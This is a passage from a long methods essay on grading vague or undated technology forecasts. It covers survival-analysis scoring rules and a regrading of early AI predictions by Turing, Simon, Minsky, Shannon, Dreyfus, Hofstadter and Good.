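One of these two was that lasers projecting images onto the retina would replace many uses of the cathode-ray tube, the bulky glass screen of older televisions. Luu had good reason to close that claim, because Dixon was writing about what would replace the tube, and retinal projection had played no part in that. Even if retinal projection succeeded later, the claim would still be wrong. An undated claim that one thing will replace another can therefore fail without a deadline if something else does so first.

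Luu gives no such reason for the other claim, that users would be able to magnify small displays, and "not yet" there amounts to "no". Dixon's overall score was 8 out of 79, and a grader who used "unresolved" would have to move any claim of this kind out of the 71 not counted as right. If there were ten such claims, the score would be 10% if they all proved wrong and 23% if they all proved right.

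Excluding undated predictions can also remove a forecaster's best work. Luu admired internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s in which Bill Gates and other executives described how the internet and the web browser would develop. The memos gave no timelines, so Luu couldn't score them in the same way as the futurists' predictions, and the strict percentages leave them out. As a general vision, Luu rated the memos on a par with the predictions of Steve Yegge, a programmer who scored seven or eight out of nine on that looser standard, and thought the memos more ambitious.

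### Missing claims that AI is impossible

Excluding undated predictions can distort the history of a field if only people on one side of a question give dates. The MIRI dataset has this problem. In the early decades of computing, many people said that human-level AI was impossible, and Armstrong's graph leaves them out because they named no year. None of the dated predictions from before the 1990s was for more than fifty years ahead. More recently, claims that human-level AI is impossible seem to have become rarer, and forecasts of a century or two more common.

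An invented example shows the effect on the averages. In 1965, five researchers say that AI will arrive in twenty years and five say it never will. In 2005, another five say twenty years, while the five sceptics now say 150 years.

| | Dated forecasts in 1965 | Dated forecasts in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Five optimists | 20 years | 20 years |
| Five sceptics | None | 150 years |
| Average of the dated forecasts | 20 years | 85 years |

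The optimists hadn't changed their predictions, and the sceptics had become more hopeful, since they went from "never" to a date. Yet the graph would make it look as if researchers had become far more cautious.

Leaving "never" forecasts unresolved also inflates the failure rate. All five dated forecasts from 1965 had failed by the end of 1985, so a grader who looked only at the graph would conclude that every researcher of the time was too optimistic, when half of them were not. A grader can't mark "never" right, but it implies "not by 1985", which has a date and was correct. Checking each "never" against the deadlines that other people set at the time would include the sceptics in the record.

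The omission also weakens one of Armstrong's conclusions. He found that modern forecasters predicted AI was about as many years away as earlier forecasters had, and he took this as a sign that modern forecasts were no better informed. But he compared only people who were willing to give a date, and the kind of person who gives one seems to have changed.

To measure the effect, a grader would have to read all 162 statements without a date and count the denials.

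### Reviews that prefer near-term claims

A reviewer can leave fewer claims unresolved by choosing mostly specific claims with short horizons. In a yearly review of AI predictions, jessicata prefers such claims because they can be evaluated sooner. In the review for 2025, jessicata judged eleven predictions about that year. One was correct, one was partly correct, and nine were false or probably false. Eight of those nine overestimated AI, and the other, jessicata's own, underestimated language models.

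These figures are weak evidence of how well people predict AI in general. As jessicata notes, someone who makes a striking near-term prediction is more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive. Someone who expects little to happen for twenty years has less reason to publish a near-term forecast. The list includes the computer scientist Andrew Ng's view that human-level AI is "decades away or longer", but nobody will be able to confirm it for many years. Reviews of this kind will therefore record failed predictions of fast progress long before they can credit anyone who correctly predicted slow progress.

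The review does avoid a subtler mistake by judging predictions about 2025 after the year is over. A prediction that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2027 but can't fail until the end of 2030. A grader who in 2027 collected every such claim that already had a verdict would therefore find a success rate of 100%. Choosing claims by their deadline, rather than by whether they have a verdict, avoids this bias.

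To put a claim on the list, jessicata has to file it under a year. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave "five to twenty" years for AI that learns as well as a person, and jessicata files this under 2045, the end of the range. jessicata also files Ng's "decades away" under 2045, though he named no year.

Readers objected to two entries. One forecaster pointed out that a claim about a new kind of language model had not yet reached its deadline of 1 February 2026. Another reader asked why a claim by the research group Forethought was listed under 2035. The group had predicted a century of technological progress within ten years, but as the reader understood it, the ten years would begin only when AI became powerful enough to transform the economy. Such a claim gives an exact length of time but no starting date, so it is undated until the event that starts the period occurs. In response,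 jessicata replaced it with a different Forethought prediction, about the growth of training runs "likely well within a decade from now". This made the list easier to grade and removed an undated claim from the record.

### For and against an open verdict

The best argument for "unresolved" is that the grader doesn't have to invent a deadline. Any imputed deadline is partly the grader's guess about what the speaker meant, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong verdict. An open verdict can't be unfair to a speaker who meant "at some point". It is also easy to correct, because the grader only has to change it when the event happens.

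Vague forecasts can be honest. Open Philanthropy notes that making an imprecise expectation precise often takes a lot of skill and effort. It accepts that people may state the imprecise version anyway to show roughly what they expect, as long as they understand that it may be impossible to judge later. Marking such a forecast wrong at an invented date would hold the speaker to a deadline they never gave.

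However, forecasters whose claims can't be marked wrong have little reason to be careful. If the forecaster with 100 claims had left the dates off the 24 that failed, those claims would now be unresolved, and all 16 remaining dated claims would be right. The introduction to Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) partly does the same by telling readers to hear "probably" before every "will" and to take all dates with "a grain of judgment". A grader who followed that instruction would have to treat even the book's dated predictions as undated.

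Luu describes two tricks that let futurists with poor records claim good ones. They make vague predictions and take credit for anything that resembles them, and they make many predictions and count only the successes. Someone with 500 predictions and a 4% success rate still has 20 correct predictions to cite. One-sided confirmation inflates a speaker's record in the same way.

The objection is strong against one-sided confirmation but much weaker against "unresolved" with bounds, because a vague speaker's open claims stay in the total and keep the lower bound low. The forecaster with 45 open claims can't honestly advertise more than "at least 31%". Readers deciding whom to trust can count a wide range against the speaker, and the grader doesn't have to call any open claim false.

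### "Right but early"

Speakers who did give a date can try to get their claims reopened after it passes. They say they were right about the event but expected it too soon.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock met this defence in his long-running studies of expert forecasters, who answered questions with horizons of one to 25 years. The questions were precise enough for him to judge the answers without controversy, so experts who were wrong could not claim that they had never named a date. One chapter of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) examines whether experts changed their beliefs as much as they should have when events proved them wrong. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists the defences he catalogued as "off on timing, close call, bad luck".

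"Off on timing" has some merit, but only after the event has arrived. Suppose an expert's theory gives a 90% chance that an event will happen by the end of 1990 and a 9% chance that it will happen in the ten years after that. A rival theory gives 30% and 15%. An observer starts out thinking the two equally likely to be correct. If 1990 ends without the event, the probability of the expert's theory falls from 50% to

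0.10 / (0.10 + 0.70) = 12.5%

An expert who says "I was only early" in 1991 gives the observer no reason to change that figure. If the event then happens in 1995, the probability becomes

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.15) = 37.5%

The late arrival restores much of the support the expert's theory lost by missing the date, but not all of it, because the rival theory gave the 1990s a higher chance. If the rival had given that decade less than 9%, the evidence would have favoured the expert's theory despite the missed date. The strength of the defence therefore depends on what other people were predicting.

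Some graders build the defence into their rules by forgiving small errors in timing. Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's business partner, credited Kurzweil with 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Counting those 12 raises the score from 78% to 86%. Luu gave the list that Diamandis cited a score of 7%. Timing can't explain most of that gap, so the two must also have disagreed about which events had happened at all.

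A lenient interpretation can also make a true prediction look inaccurate. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, Mullins (2018), which interpreted each one as saying that an event would first occur in approximately a certain year. This made it possible to call a forecast approximately correct, but Open Philanthropy found that it also led to counterintuitive verdicts in many cases. For example, a 1970 prediction that a machine would exist "by 2000" would be counted as 25 years off if the machine appeared in 1975, even though the prediction was true.

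It is better to record the verdict and the size of the error separately. A prediction for 1990 that came true in 1995 would be marked wrong, with a note that its date was five years too early. Readers who care mainly about the direction of technology can then give it some credit. Luu reports the argument that a forecaster whose bold predictions all come true ten years late would still be worth reading, but accepts it only if the successful predictions are bold. Most of Kurzweil's were not. One was that there would be no global economic collapse, from which a reader learns little about his theory of accelerating progress.

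A speaker who says "I was early" when the event still hasn't happened is replacing "by 1990" with "eventually". The grader should keep the original verdict and, if the speaker wants the new version on record, enter it as a separate claim.

### Dates that recede

Some speakers move the date before or after it arrives. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years people's remaining life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. The latest version of this prediction that Luu cites, from 2016, gives a date of 2029. The deadline had moved from 2011 to 2029, so the predicted event was 13 years away instead of ten.

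In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata marks this mostly false. In 2025 Musk said superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure", which jessicata lists as a new claim.

A receding date doesn't prove bad faith. Someone may honestly believe that a breakthrough has the same chance of happening in every year, say 5%. The wait until the chance of success reaches one half is then

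ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = 13.5 years

and it is still 13.5 years after a decade without success. This speaker's best guess recedes by exactly one year per year. A decade of failure should make the speaker wonder whether 5% was too high, and lowering it would make the date recede faster still, as Kurzweil's did. But a person with this belief should say "an even chance by 1984", not "by 1984", and a grader may hold anyone who says the latter to it.

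Restatements also affect the count. Suppose the grader has defined "soon" as within five years, a forecaster says "soon" at the end of 1970, 1975, 1980 and 1985, and the event happens in 1988.

| What the grader counts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement, with its own deadline | 1 | 3 |
| The earliest statement only | 0 | 1 |
| The latest statement only | 1 | 0 |
| Every statement, left open until the event | 4 | 0 |

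Counting only the latest statement lets a speaker avoid each failure by repeating the prediction. Leaving every statement open is worse, since it credits the speaker four times for one event. Counting only the earliest, as Sotala did when he tested the Maes–Garreau law, prevents both problems but ignores anything the speaker learned later. Counting every statement with its own deadline gives the fullest record, provided the grader groups the four statements and doesn't treat them as independent evidence.

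A grader should never close a dated claim because the speaker later restated it. If someone says "by 1990" in 1970 and "by 2000" in 1985, the first claim stays open until the end of 1990 and is then graded. Otherwise, speakers could cancel any prediction that was about to fail. The revision should count as a separate forecast, and a grader who wants to reward learning can compare the errors of the two forecasts.

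Undated claims need a different rule, because they have no deadline to wait for. A restatement should close an undated claim in three situations:

- The speaker admits that the earlier claim was wrong. The grader marks it wrong.
- The speaker gives a new date that no reasonable reading of the earlier words would allow. Someone who said "soon" in 1970 and says "not before 2010" in 1985 has abandoned "soon", and the grader can count the earlier claim as wrong, even if the event unexpectedly arrives in 1988.
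- The speaker replaces "eventually" with a date. The dated version takes over in the count, because otherwise the speaker would still have an open claim about the same event after the date had failed.

Merely repeating "eventually" closes nothing and adds nothing, so the grader should count it once.

These rules work only if the grader has the original wording. The 1968 edition of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted at the start that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Luu reports that when this didn't happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". A grader with only the later edition would unknowingly give him ten extra years, so the record should include the edition and date of each claim.

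## Scoring against a range of possible deadlines

A grader who distrusts any single invented deadline can score the prediction against several and report a result between right and wrong. This requires a probability distribution, and two kinds are easy to confuse. One describes what the speaker meant, such as how likely it is that "soon" allowed five, ten or thirty years. The other describes when the speaker expected the event to happen.

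Someone who says "I give it a 70% chance by the end of 1990" sets a clear deadline but is unsure the event will happen by then. With "It will certainly happen soon", the speaker is sure the event will happen in time, but readers don't know the intended deadline. They can estimate the range of possible deadlines from the speaker's words, while the range of arrival dates depends on what the speaker believed.

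### The share of deadlines met

To deal with unclear meaning, a grader can ask several readers to give the claim a deadline and award it the share of those deadlines that the event met. Suppose five readers see a claim from the end of 1970 that machines will "soon" translate novels as well as people do. They choose the ends of 1975, 1980, 1980, 1985 and 2000. If machines pass the test in 1983, they meet the deadlines of 1985 and 2000, and the claim earns 2/5. With n deadlines D₁ to Dₙ and an event at time T, the rule is

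credit = (number of deadlines Dᵢ with Dᵢ ≥ T) / n

Until the event happens, the claim is partly failed and partly open. The open share is the most it can still earn.

| Date of the check, with no event so far | Failed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1978 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| End of 1982 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| End of 1990 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| End of 2001 | 5/5 | 0 |

A grader can read 2/5 as a 40% probability that the claim was right, or as the claim being 0.4 right, depending on how they think vague words work. But 2/5 is not the probability the speaker gave the event, so scoring it as a probability forecast would penalise the speaker for the readers' disagreement.

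The readers should work separately, see the whole passage and choose a deadline before they learn the outcome. Some may say that a word such as "eventually" sets no deadline. If one reader in five says so, a fifth of the claim stays open unless the event happens.

Averaging can hide a consistent difference between strict and lenient readers. In the earlier example of ten claims, nine came true, after waits of 5 to 48 years. If the five readers apply their horizons of 5, 10, 10, 15 and 30 years to these claims, they count 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5 of them as right. The average is 2 out of 10, but the most lenient reader counts five times as many successes as the strictest, so a grader should publish the range as well as the average.

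The method also favours vague speakers. If a speaker replaces "within ten years" with "in time", readers will choose later deadlines, so the claim's credit can rise but not fall. Publishing the median deadline beside the credit lets others see how much time the claim was given to come true.

### The claim as a forecast of arrival time

A grader can instead treat the claim as a forecast of the arrival date and score how much probability it gave to what happened. The simplest version needs one number, the speaker's implied median H, which is the number of years by which the speaker thought the event as likely as not to have happened. It also assumes that the chance of the event is the same in every year that begins without it. The probability of no event by year t is then

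S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

For H = 15, the yearly chance is about 4.5%. The probability of still waiting is 0.5 after 15 years and 0.25 after 30.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and lower numbers are worse. If 30 years have passed without the event, the score so far is ln 0.25 = −1.39. If the event happened during year 13, the forecast had given that year a probability of

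S(12) − S(13) = 0.574 − 0.548 = 0.026

and the score is ln 0.026 = −3.65.

These two scores seem to be in the wrong order. An event in year 13 is close to the median of 15, while an event that still hasn't happened after 30 years is already 15 years past its median. The overdue forecast scores better because its score is only provisional.

### Why an open claim scores too well

The 25% left after 30 years covers every later year, so no single one of those years can have a probability above 25%. If the event happens in a later year y, the final score is

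ln p(y) = ln S(30) + ln p(y | no event by year 30)

The last term is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be above zero, and the final score can't be higher than the provisional score of −1.39. If the event came in year 31, the final score would be −4.48, compared with −3.65 for an event in year 13.

The size of the gap also depends on the unit of time. If the grader asked for the month of the event rather than the year, the event in year 13 would have a probability of about 0.002 and a score of about −6.1. If the grader asked only for the decade, the score would be −1.46. The open score is −1.39 in all three cases, because "no event in 30 years" is the same outcome in months, years or decades. A grader who ranked speakers by their average scores would therefore reward those with the most open claims.

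Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, found this effect in simulated data. When they kept the distribution of event times the same but raised the share of cases with no recorded event from about 24% to about 64%, every model's score looked substantially better. They advise comparing such scores only within one dataset.

One remedy is to subtract the score of a common reference forecast for the same event and evaluation date. With a reference median of 30 years, the forecast with H = 15 scores 0.40 better than the reference if the event comes in year 13, and 0.69 worse if the event hasn't happened after 30 years. The unit of time then has almost no effect, and the near miss ranks above the late forecast, as it should. The difference for an open claim is still provisional and isn't an upper limit, since an event in year 31 would shrink the deficit from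 0.69 to 0.01.

### A survival curve for a set of claims

Statisticians call an event censored when they know only that its date lies after the last observation. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who is still alive when a study ends. Similarly, when a prediction hasn't come true by the evaluation date, the grader knows only that the full wait will be longer than the wait so far.

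The Kaplan–Meier method, published in 1958, uses that partial knowledge to estimate the share of events that are still to come after each length of time. At each waiting time tᵢ when events happen, let nᵢ be the number of claims that have been waiting at least that long, and dᵢ the number that come true at that moment. The estimated share still waiting after time t is the product

Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all tᵢ ≤ t

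An open claim counts in nᵢ for as long as the grader has observed it, then drops out without counting as a success or a failure. The table shows eight invented claims, with an evaluation date at the end of 2025.

| Years after the claim | What happens | Claims under observation just before | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Observation ends for an open claim from 2015 | 8 | 100% |
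| 12 | A claim comes true | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| 15 | A claim comes true | 6 | 5/7 = 71% |
| 20 | A claim comes true | 5 | 4/7 = 57% |
| 25 | Observation ends for an open claim from 2000 | 4 | 57% |
| 30 | A claim comes true | 3 | 8/21 = 38% |
| 40 | Observation ends for an open claim from 1985 | 2 | 38% |
| 65 | Observation ends for an open claim from 1960 | 1 | 38% |

The estimated median wait is 30 years, when the share of claims still unfulfilled first falls below half. Using only the four claims that came true would give a median of 17.5 years because it would leave out the longest waits.

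The survival curve, which shows how long the events took, also gives a success rate for every possible deadline. An estimated 43% of the claims come true within 20 years, and 62% within 30. A grader can combine these rates with the horizons that readers thought the speakers meant, which were 5, 10, 10, 15 and 30 years. The success rates at those horizons are 0%, 0%, 0%, 29% and 62%, and their average is 18%.

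The estimate assumes that how long a claim has been observed is unrelated to how long the event takes. This assumption can easily fail for predictions. Recent claims have been observed for the shortest time, and if they concern harder technologies than the old ones did, the curve will understate how common long waits are. The estimate is also very rough with eight claims, because everything after year 25 depends on three of them.

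### What the proofs establish

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. With a rule that isn't proper, a grader could rank a false forecast above a correct one even with unlimited data.

For censored outcomes, the log score takes the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the event's date if the event has happened, or to a longer wait if it hasn't. This rule produced the scores of −3.65 and −1.39. Rindt and colleagues prove that it is proper. They fix the date when observation ends and split the expected loss from a false forecast into two parts, one from misjudging whether the event will happen by that date and one from misjudging when it will happen if it does. Both parts are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure the distance between two distributions and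 are never negative, so a false forecast can't score better on average than the true one.

Several rules that look as reasonable fail this test. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed the survival-CRPS, which penalises probability placed on dates before the event and, if the event has happened, on dates after it. Rindt and colleagues showed that the rule is not proper, although the paper said it was. If observation always ends on the same date, a forecaster gets the best score by saying that the event is certain to happen by then. An open claim incurs no penalty for probability placed after the cut-off, so moving that probability to just before the cut-off adds almost no penalty. In their example, where lower is better, the true distribution scored 3.884 and a false one scored 1.646. A grader who used this rule to judge old AI predictions on a fixed evaluation date would reward overconfidence.

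*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general fix. The grader first censors the forecast in the same way as the outcome, merging all the probability after the cut-off into a single result, "not yet", and then applies an ordinary proper score. For the log score, this gives the rule that Rindt and colleagues had proved proper. For the survival-CRPS, it ends the second penalty at the cut-off, which removes the reward for false certainty.

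An open score can be completed by using the speaker's own forecast to estimate when the event will come, but the result may favor a false forecast over the true one. Jonkers and colleagues tested scores that fill gaps this way, and in three of four simulated settings, a log score of this type ranked the true forecast second, behind a false one. Their own version of the log score ranked the true forecast first in all four.

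The proofs also assume that the time when observation ends is independent of the time of the event, given what is known about each case. According to Jonkers and colleagues, this holds automatically if the design of the study fixes the cut-off. For example, a grader could announce in 2020 that the evaluation date will be the end of 2025. The assumption fails if the grader instead decides to review old translation forecasts because a machine has just passed the test, since the event then determines the evaluation date.

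Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, studied a version of the log score that divides time into intervals, like the yearly scores here. If the evaluation date falls inside an interval, the score must include a weight for the chance that the event will come before the interval ends, and calculating that weight correctly requires the true distribution, which nobody has. The weight is zero if the evaluation date falls at the end of an interval, so a grader who scores by the year can avoid the problem by choosing 31 December.

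A proper scoring rule can still give the wrong ranking in a small sample. In one simulation by Zobolas and colleagues, the log score occasionally ranked a false model above the true one when the test set had 25 cases or fewer. They recommend at least 50 to 100 cases for reliable evaluation. The 95 dated statements in the MIRI dataset are about enough, but few speakers have made that many predictions.

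Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can expect to score best by reporting their real probabilities, but someone who said "soon" in 1970 didn't report any. If the grader supplies the whole distribution, the score measures the grader's guess as well as the speaker's foresight, and using a proper rule doesn't make that guess accurate.

### The constant yearly chance

If the yearly chance is constant, the event is most likely to happen in the first year, because it can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened already. Few people who predict a difficult invention would accept this, since they usually expect the chance to be low at first and higher once the research has advanced.

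A second number, k, allows for that:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

H is still the median. With k = 1 the yearly chance is constant, and with k = 3 it rises roughly with the square of elapsed time, which concentrates the forecast around the median.

| Outcome, with H = 15 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens in year 13 | −3.65 | −2.74 |
| No event after 30 years (provisional) | −1.39 | −5.55 |

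The concentrated forecast scores better if the event comes near the median and much worse if it comes very late. A grader can therefore turn a modest penalty for an open claim into a severe one by changing only k, even though the speaker's words and the median stay the same.

Assuming a constant chance can also give a better score to a speaker whose best guess was further off. For an event in year 13, a median of 13 years scores −3.60, but a median of about nine years scores −3.53. The shorter median does slightly better because this curve puts so much probability on late dates that shifting some of it earlier helps.

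### The invented median

The value of H matters most when the grader wants to rank speakers. Suppose that at the end of 1970 Ann says machines will "soon" translate novels as well as people do, while Ben says there is an even chance they will do so by the end of 2000. Ben's statement gives a median of 30 years, but the grader has to assume one for Ann. The table uses the constant yearly chance for both.

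| Median | No event by the end of 1982 (provisional) | Event in 1983 | Event in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 3 years | −2.77 | −4.35 | −10.59 |
| Ann, 5 years | −1.66 | −3.71 | −7.45 |
| Ann, 10 years | −0.83 | −3.54 | −5.41 |
| Ann, 15 years | −0.55 | −3.65 | −4.90 |
| Ben, 30 years | −0.28 | −4.06 | −4.68 |

At the end of 1982 Ben leads whichever of these medians the grader gives Ann, because a longer median always scores better until the event happens. If the event then comes in 1983, Ann overtakes him with a median of 5, 10 or 15 years, but not with one of 3. The order changes at a median of about 3.6 years. If the event comes in 2010, Ben is ahead with all four medians. Ann could beat him only with a median between about 25 and 30 years, which is an unlikely reading of "soon".

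For two medians A < B, the date of the event that makes the scores equal is approximately

t = ln(B/A) / [ln 2 × (1/A − 1/B)]

With medians of 15 and 30 years, t is 30 years, so the forecaster with the shorter median wins only if the event comes within 30 years. With medians of 5 and 30 years, t is about 15.5 years, so a grader who shortens Ann's median from 15 to 5 years roughly halves the time in which she can win.

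A grader can't use the readers' deadlines as medians, because a speaker who says "soon" presumably thinks the event is more likely than not to happen by the deadline. If Ann was 90% sure of success within ten years, the assumption of a constant yearly chance gives her a median of 3.0 years, not 10. For an event in 1983, that lowers her score from −3.54 to −4.35 and puts her behind Ben. The 90% is another invented number, so readers should estimate the median directly, and the grader should publish the ranking that each estimate produces.

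### "Eventually" and a chance of never

For "eventually", assuming a constant yearly chance gives an absurd result. The formula treats the event as almost certain given enough time, so a long wait counts heavily against the speaker. With H = 15, the provisional score falls to −4.62 after a century without the event, although the speaker never said it would happen within a century.

The grader can correct this by setting aside a probability π that the event never happens:

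S(t) = π + (1 − π) × 2^(−t/H)

H is now the median wait if the event happens at all. With π = 0.2 and H = 15, the provisional score is −0.92 after 30 years and −1.57 after 100, and it cannot fall below ln 0.2 = −1.61. But the speaker scores slightly lower if the event does happen. For example, an event in year 13 scores −3.88 instead of −3.65.

The same formula can score sceptics, whom a chart of predicted dates leaves out. If a sceptic allowed a 10% chance that the event would ever happen, π is 0.9. With the same H, the sceptic's provisional score after 30 years is −0.08, but an event in year 13 would lower it to −5.95. Someone who ruled the event out entirely has π = 1 and would score minus infinity if it happened, so a grader who doesn't want one claim to determine the whole average has to assume that every sceptic allowed at least a small chance.

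Speakers seldom state π, and we can't determine it from the outcomes so far. In the survival table, 38% of the events have not happened after 65 years, and the data don't show how many of those are impossible rather than slow. Jonkers and colleagues point out more generally that no score based on observed outcomes can separate forecasts that differ only after the cut-off. Suppose two people in 1970 gave identical probabilities for every year to 2020, adding up to 75%. One gave the remaining 25% to "never" and the other gave it to the rest of the 21st century. Their scores at the end of 2020 would be the same, whether or not the event had happened.

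Zobolas and colleagues found that the log score can be improper when an event might never happen. In their example, the true chance was 20%, but a forecast of 10% scored better. This can happen only if, in some cases, the event never happens and observation never ends. A fixed evaluation date prevents this by ending observation of every claim still open.

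## How the grading rule changes verdicts on past AI predictions

Applying several grading rules to the same predictions shows how much the choice of rule matters. The ten predictions below come from seven people who wrote about machine intelligence between 1951 and 1979. Eight give no date or only a vague time word. The other two name a number of years or a century and serve as controls, since no rule should change a deadline that the speaker set.

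### What the speakers said

Famous AI predictions often circulate without their context. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of them for Open Philanthropy and often found that later accounts differed from the originals. The ages below are those the speakers reached in the year of the claim.

Three predictions concern machines that match or surpass general human intelligence. In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said at 41 that machines would "in a visible future" handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 34, said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." A strict grader would exclude this because of the word "may", but Minsky had just called himself very optimistic, so treating it as a forecast is reasonable. In 1967, at 40, he wrote that "within a generation"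 the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk, at 39, that people should expect machines to take control "at some stage". Claude Shannon wrote in 1963, at 47, that machines clever enough to take over were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In the same article, he expected computers to eventually make many low-level decisions and replace people in many "semirote" (partly routine) activities.

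Two sceptics predicted limits on computer chess. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then 36, sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He put chess in one where digital computers could do only a little, and wrote that significant progress there "must await computers of an entirely different sort". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated, using that label himself, that programs able to beat everyone at chess "will not be exclusively chess programs" and might prefer to talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). Hofstadter was 34, since *The man who would teach machines to think* gives his age as 35 when the book won the 1980 Pulitzer Prize.

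One of the controls is Simon's statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, like many lists, dates it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs in rough, irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment. That makes the quotation less extreme than it sounds, but his claim about what machines would be technically able to do was wrong by either deadline.

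The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the other control. In 1965, at 49, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, "within the twentieth century". Good made several forecasts on the subject:

- In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, provided it came within a century. That gives a range from 1972 to 1989.
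- In 1962 he gave 1978 as the year of an explosion in science led by machines.
- In 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

At the end of 2000, Good's 1965 forecast had just failed, but his 1970 forecast still had until 2004.

### Four rules and their settings

Nobody can regrade predictions as well known as these without hindsight, so the grader should at least publish the settings with the verdicts. The four rules here work as follows:

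- The time-word rule gives "a visible future" 20 years and "a generation" 30. "A long way in the future" means at least 43 years, which is 4.3 times a ten-year "soon", the ratio from the survey by Kenneweg and colleagues. "Our lifetime" ends when the speaker dies. "Eventually" gets no number, and neither does a denial without a time word.
- The context rule takes a date from the same text or from a forecast that the text answers. If there is none, it uses another forecast by the speaker or by a colleague whom the speaker cites.
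- The lifetime rule takes the year in which the speaker turned 80, or would have done.
- The open rule ignores time words and leaves all eight claims without a deadline.

When a rule gives a denial a deadline, the denial is right if that date passes without the event.

The context rule needs the most research. Turing's date comes from another of his forecasts, which Armstrong and Sotala summarise as a 30% pass rate on the Turing test by 2000. In his 1957 talk, Simon also gave computers ten years to become world chess champion, so his "visible future" ends in 1967. Minsky said that Simon and his colleagues agreed with him, so both of Minsky's claims get Simon's twenty years. Elsewhere in his article, Shannon looks ten or twenty years ahead, which gives 1983. Dreyfus was answering Simon's ten-year forecasts. Hofstadter recalls in his book that people once gave computers ten years to win the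 championship, and that after ten years the day still seemed more than ten years off, which gives 1989.

Some of these borrowed dates fit the predictions badly. A machine could pass a five-minute conversation test long before machines took control of anything, so 2000 is probably too early a deadline for Turing's claim that they would take control. Simon may also have expected machines to master chess well before they could do everything else.

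### Which events have happened

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. Computers had taken over much payroll, billing and telephone-switching work well before 1983. Machines have not taken control of human affairs.

People disagree about whether machines have reached general human-level intelligence. jessicata marked Elon Musk's forecast for 2025 mostly false, but warned that AI's uneven abilities make such claims difficult to evaluate. AGIRecord's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in an online register of predictions, says that the general-intelligence problem is still unsolved, and *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* also calls human-level AI unrealised. Some forecasters expected machines to have reached it by now. In a prediction jessicata collected in 2025, David Patterson said there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of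 2026.

The verdicts in the table follow the sceptics' view that human-level AI has not arrived. An asterisk marks each verdict that would change to "right" for a reader who thinks it has. The verdicts for December 2026 are based on the situation in early October, since no deadline falls between those dates.

### The regraded predictions

Each cell gives the verdict at the end of 2000, then the verdict in December 2026, with the deadline in brackets.

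| Prediction, year and speaker's age | Time words | Context | Lifetime to 80 | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 (39): machines will take control | Unresolved, unresolved (none) | Wrong, wrong (2000) | Wrong, wrong (1992) | Unresolved, unresolved |
| Simon, 1957 (41): machines will handle the full range of human problems | Wrong, wrong (1977) | Wrong, wrong (1967) | Wrong, wrong (1996) | Unresolved, unresolved* |
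| Minsky, 1961 (34): machines will surpass people in general intelligence | Unresolved, wrong (2016) | Wrong, wrong (1981) | Unresolved, wrong (2007) | Unresolved, unresolved* |
| Shannon, 1963 (47): computers will replace people in many partly routine activities | Right, right (none) | Right, right (1983) | Right, right (1996) | Right, right |
| Shannon, 1963 (47): machines will not take over for a long time, if ever | Unresolved, right (2006) | Right, right (1983) | Right, right (1996) | Unresolved, unresolved |
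| Dreyfus, 1965 (36): digital computers will not master chess | Wrong, wrong (none) | Right, right (1967) | Wrong, wrong (2009) | Wrong, wrong |
| Minsky, 1967 (40): the problem of AI will be substantially solved | Wrong, wrong (1997) | Wrong, wrong (1987) | Unresolved, wrong (2007) | Unresolved, unresolved* |
| Hofstadter, 1979 (34): no program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Wrong, wrong (none) | Right, right (1989) | Wrong, wrong (2025) | Wrong, wrong |
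| Control: Simon, 1960 (44): machines will be able to do any human work | Wrong, wrong (1980) | Wrong, wrong (1980) | Wrong, wrong (1980) | Wrong, wrong (1980) |
| Control: Good, 1965 (49): someone will build an ultraintelligent machine | Wrong, wrong (2000) | Wrong, wrong (2000) | Wrong, wrong (2000) | Wrong, wrong (2000) |

Both controls are graded wrong in every column. Of the other eight predictions, only Shannon's forecast about partly routine work has the same verdict under all four rules at both dates. The next table gives the number of each verdict for those eight.

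| Rule | End of 2000 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
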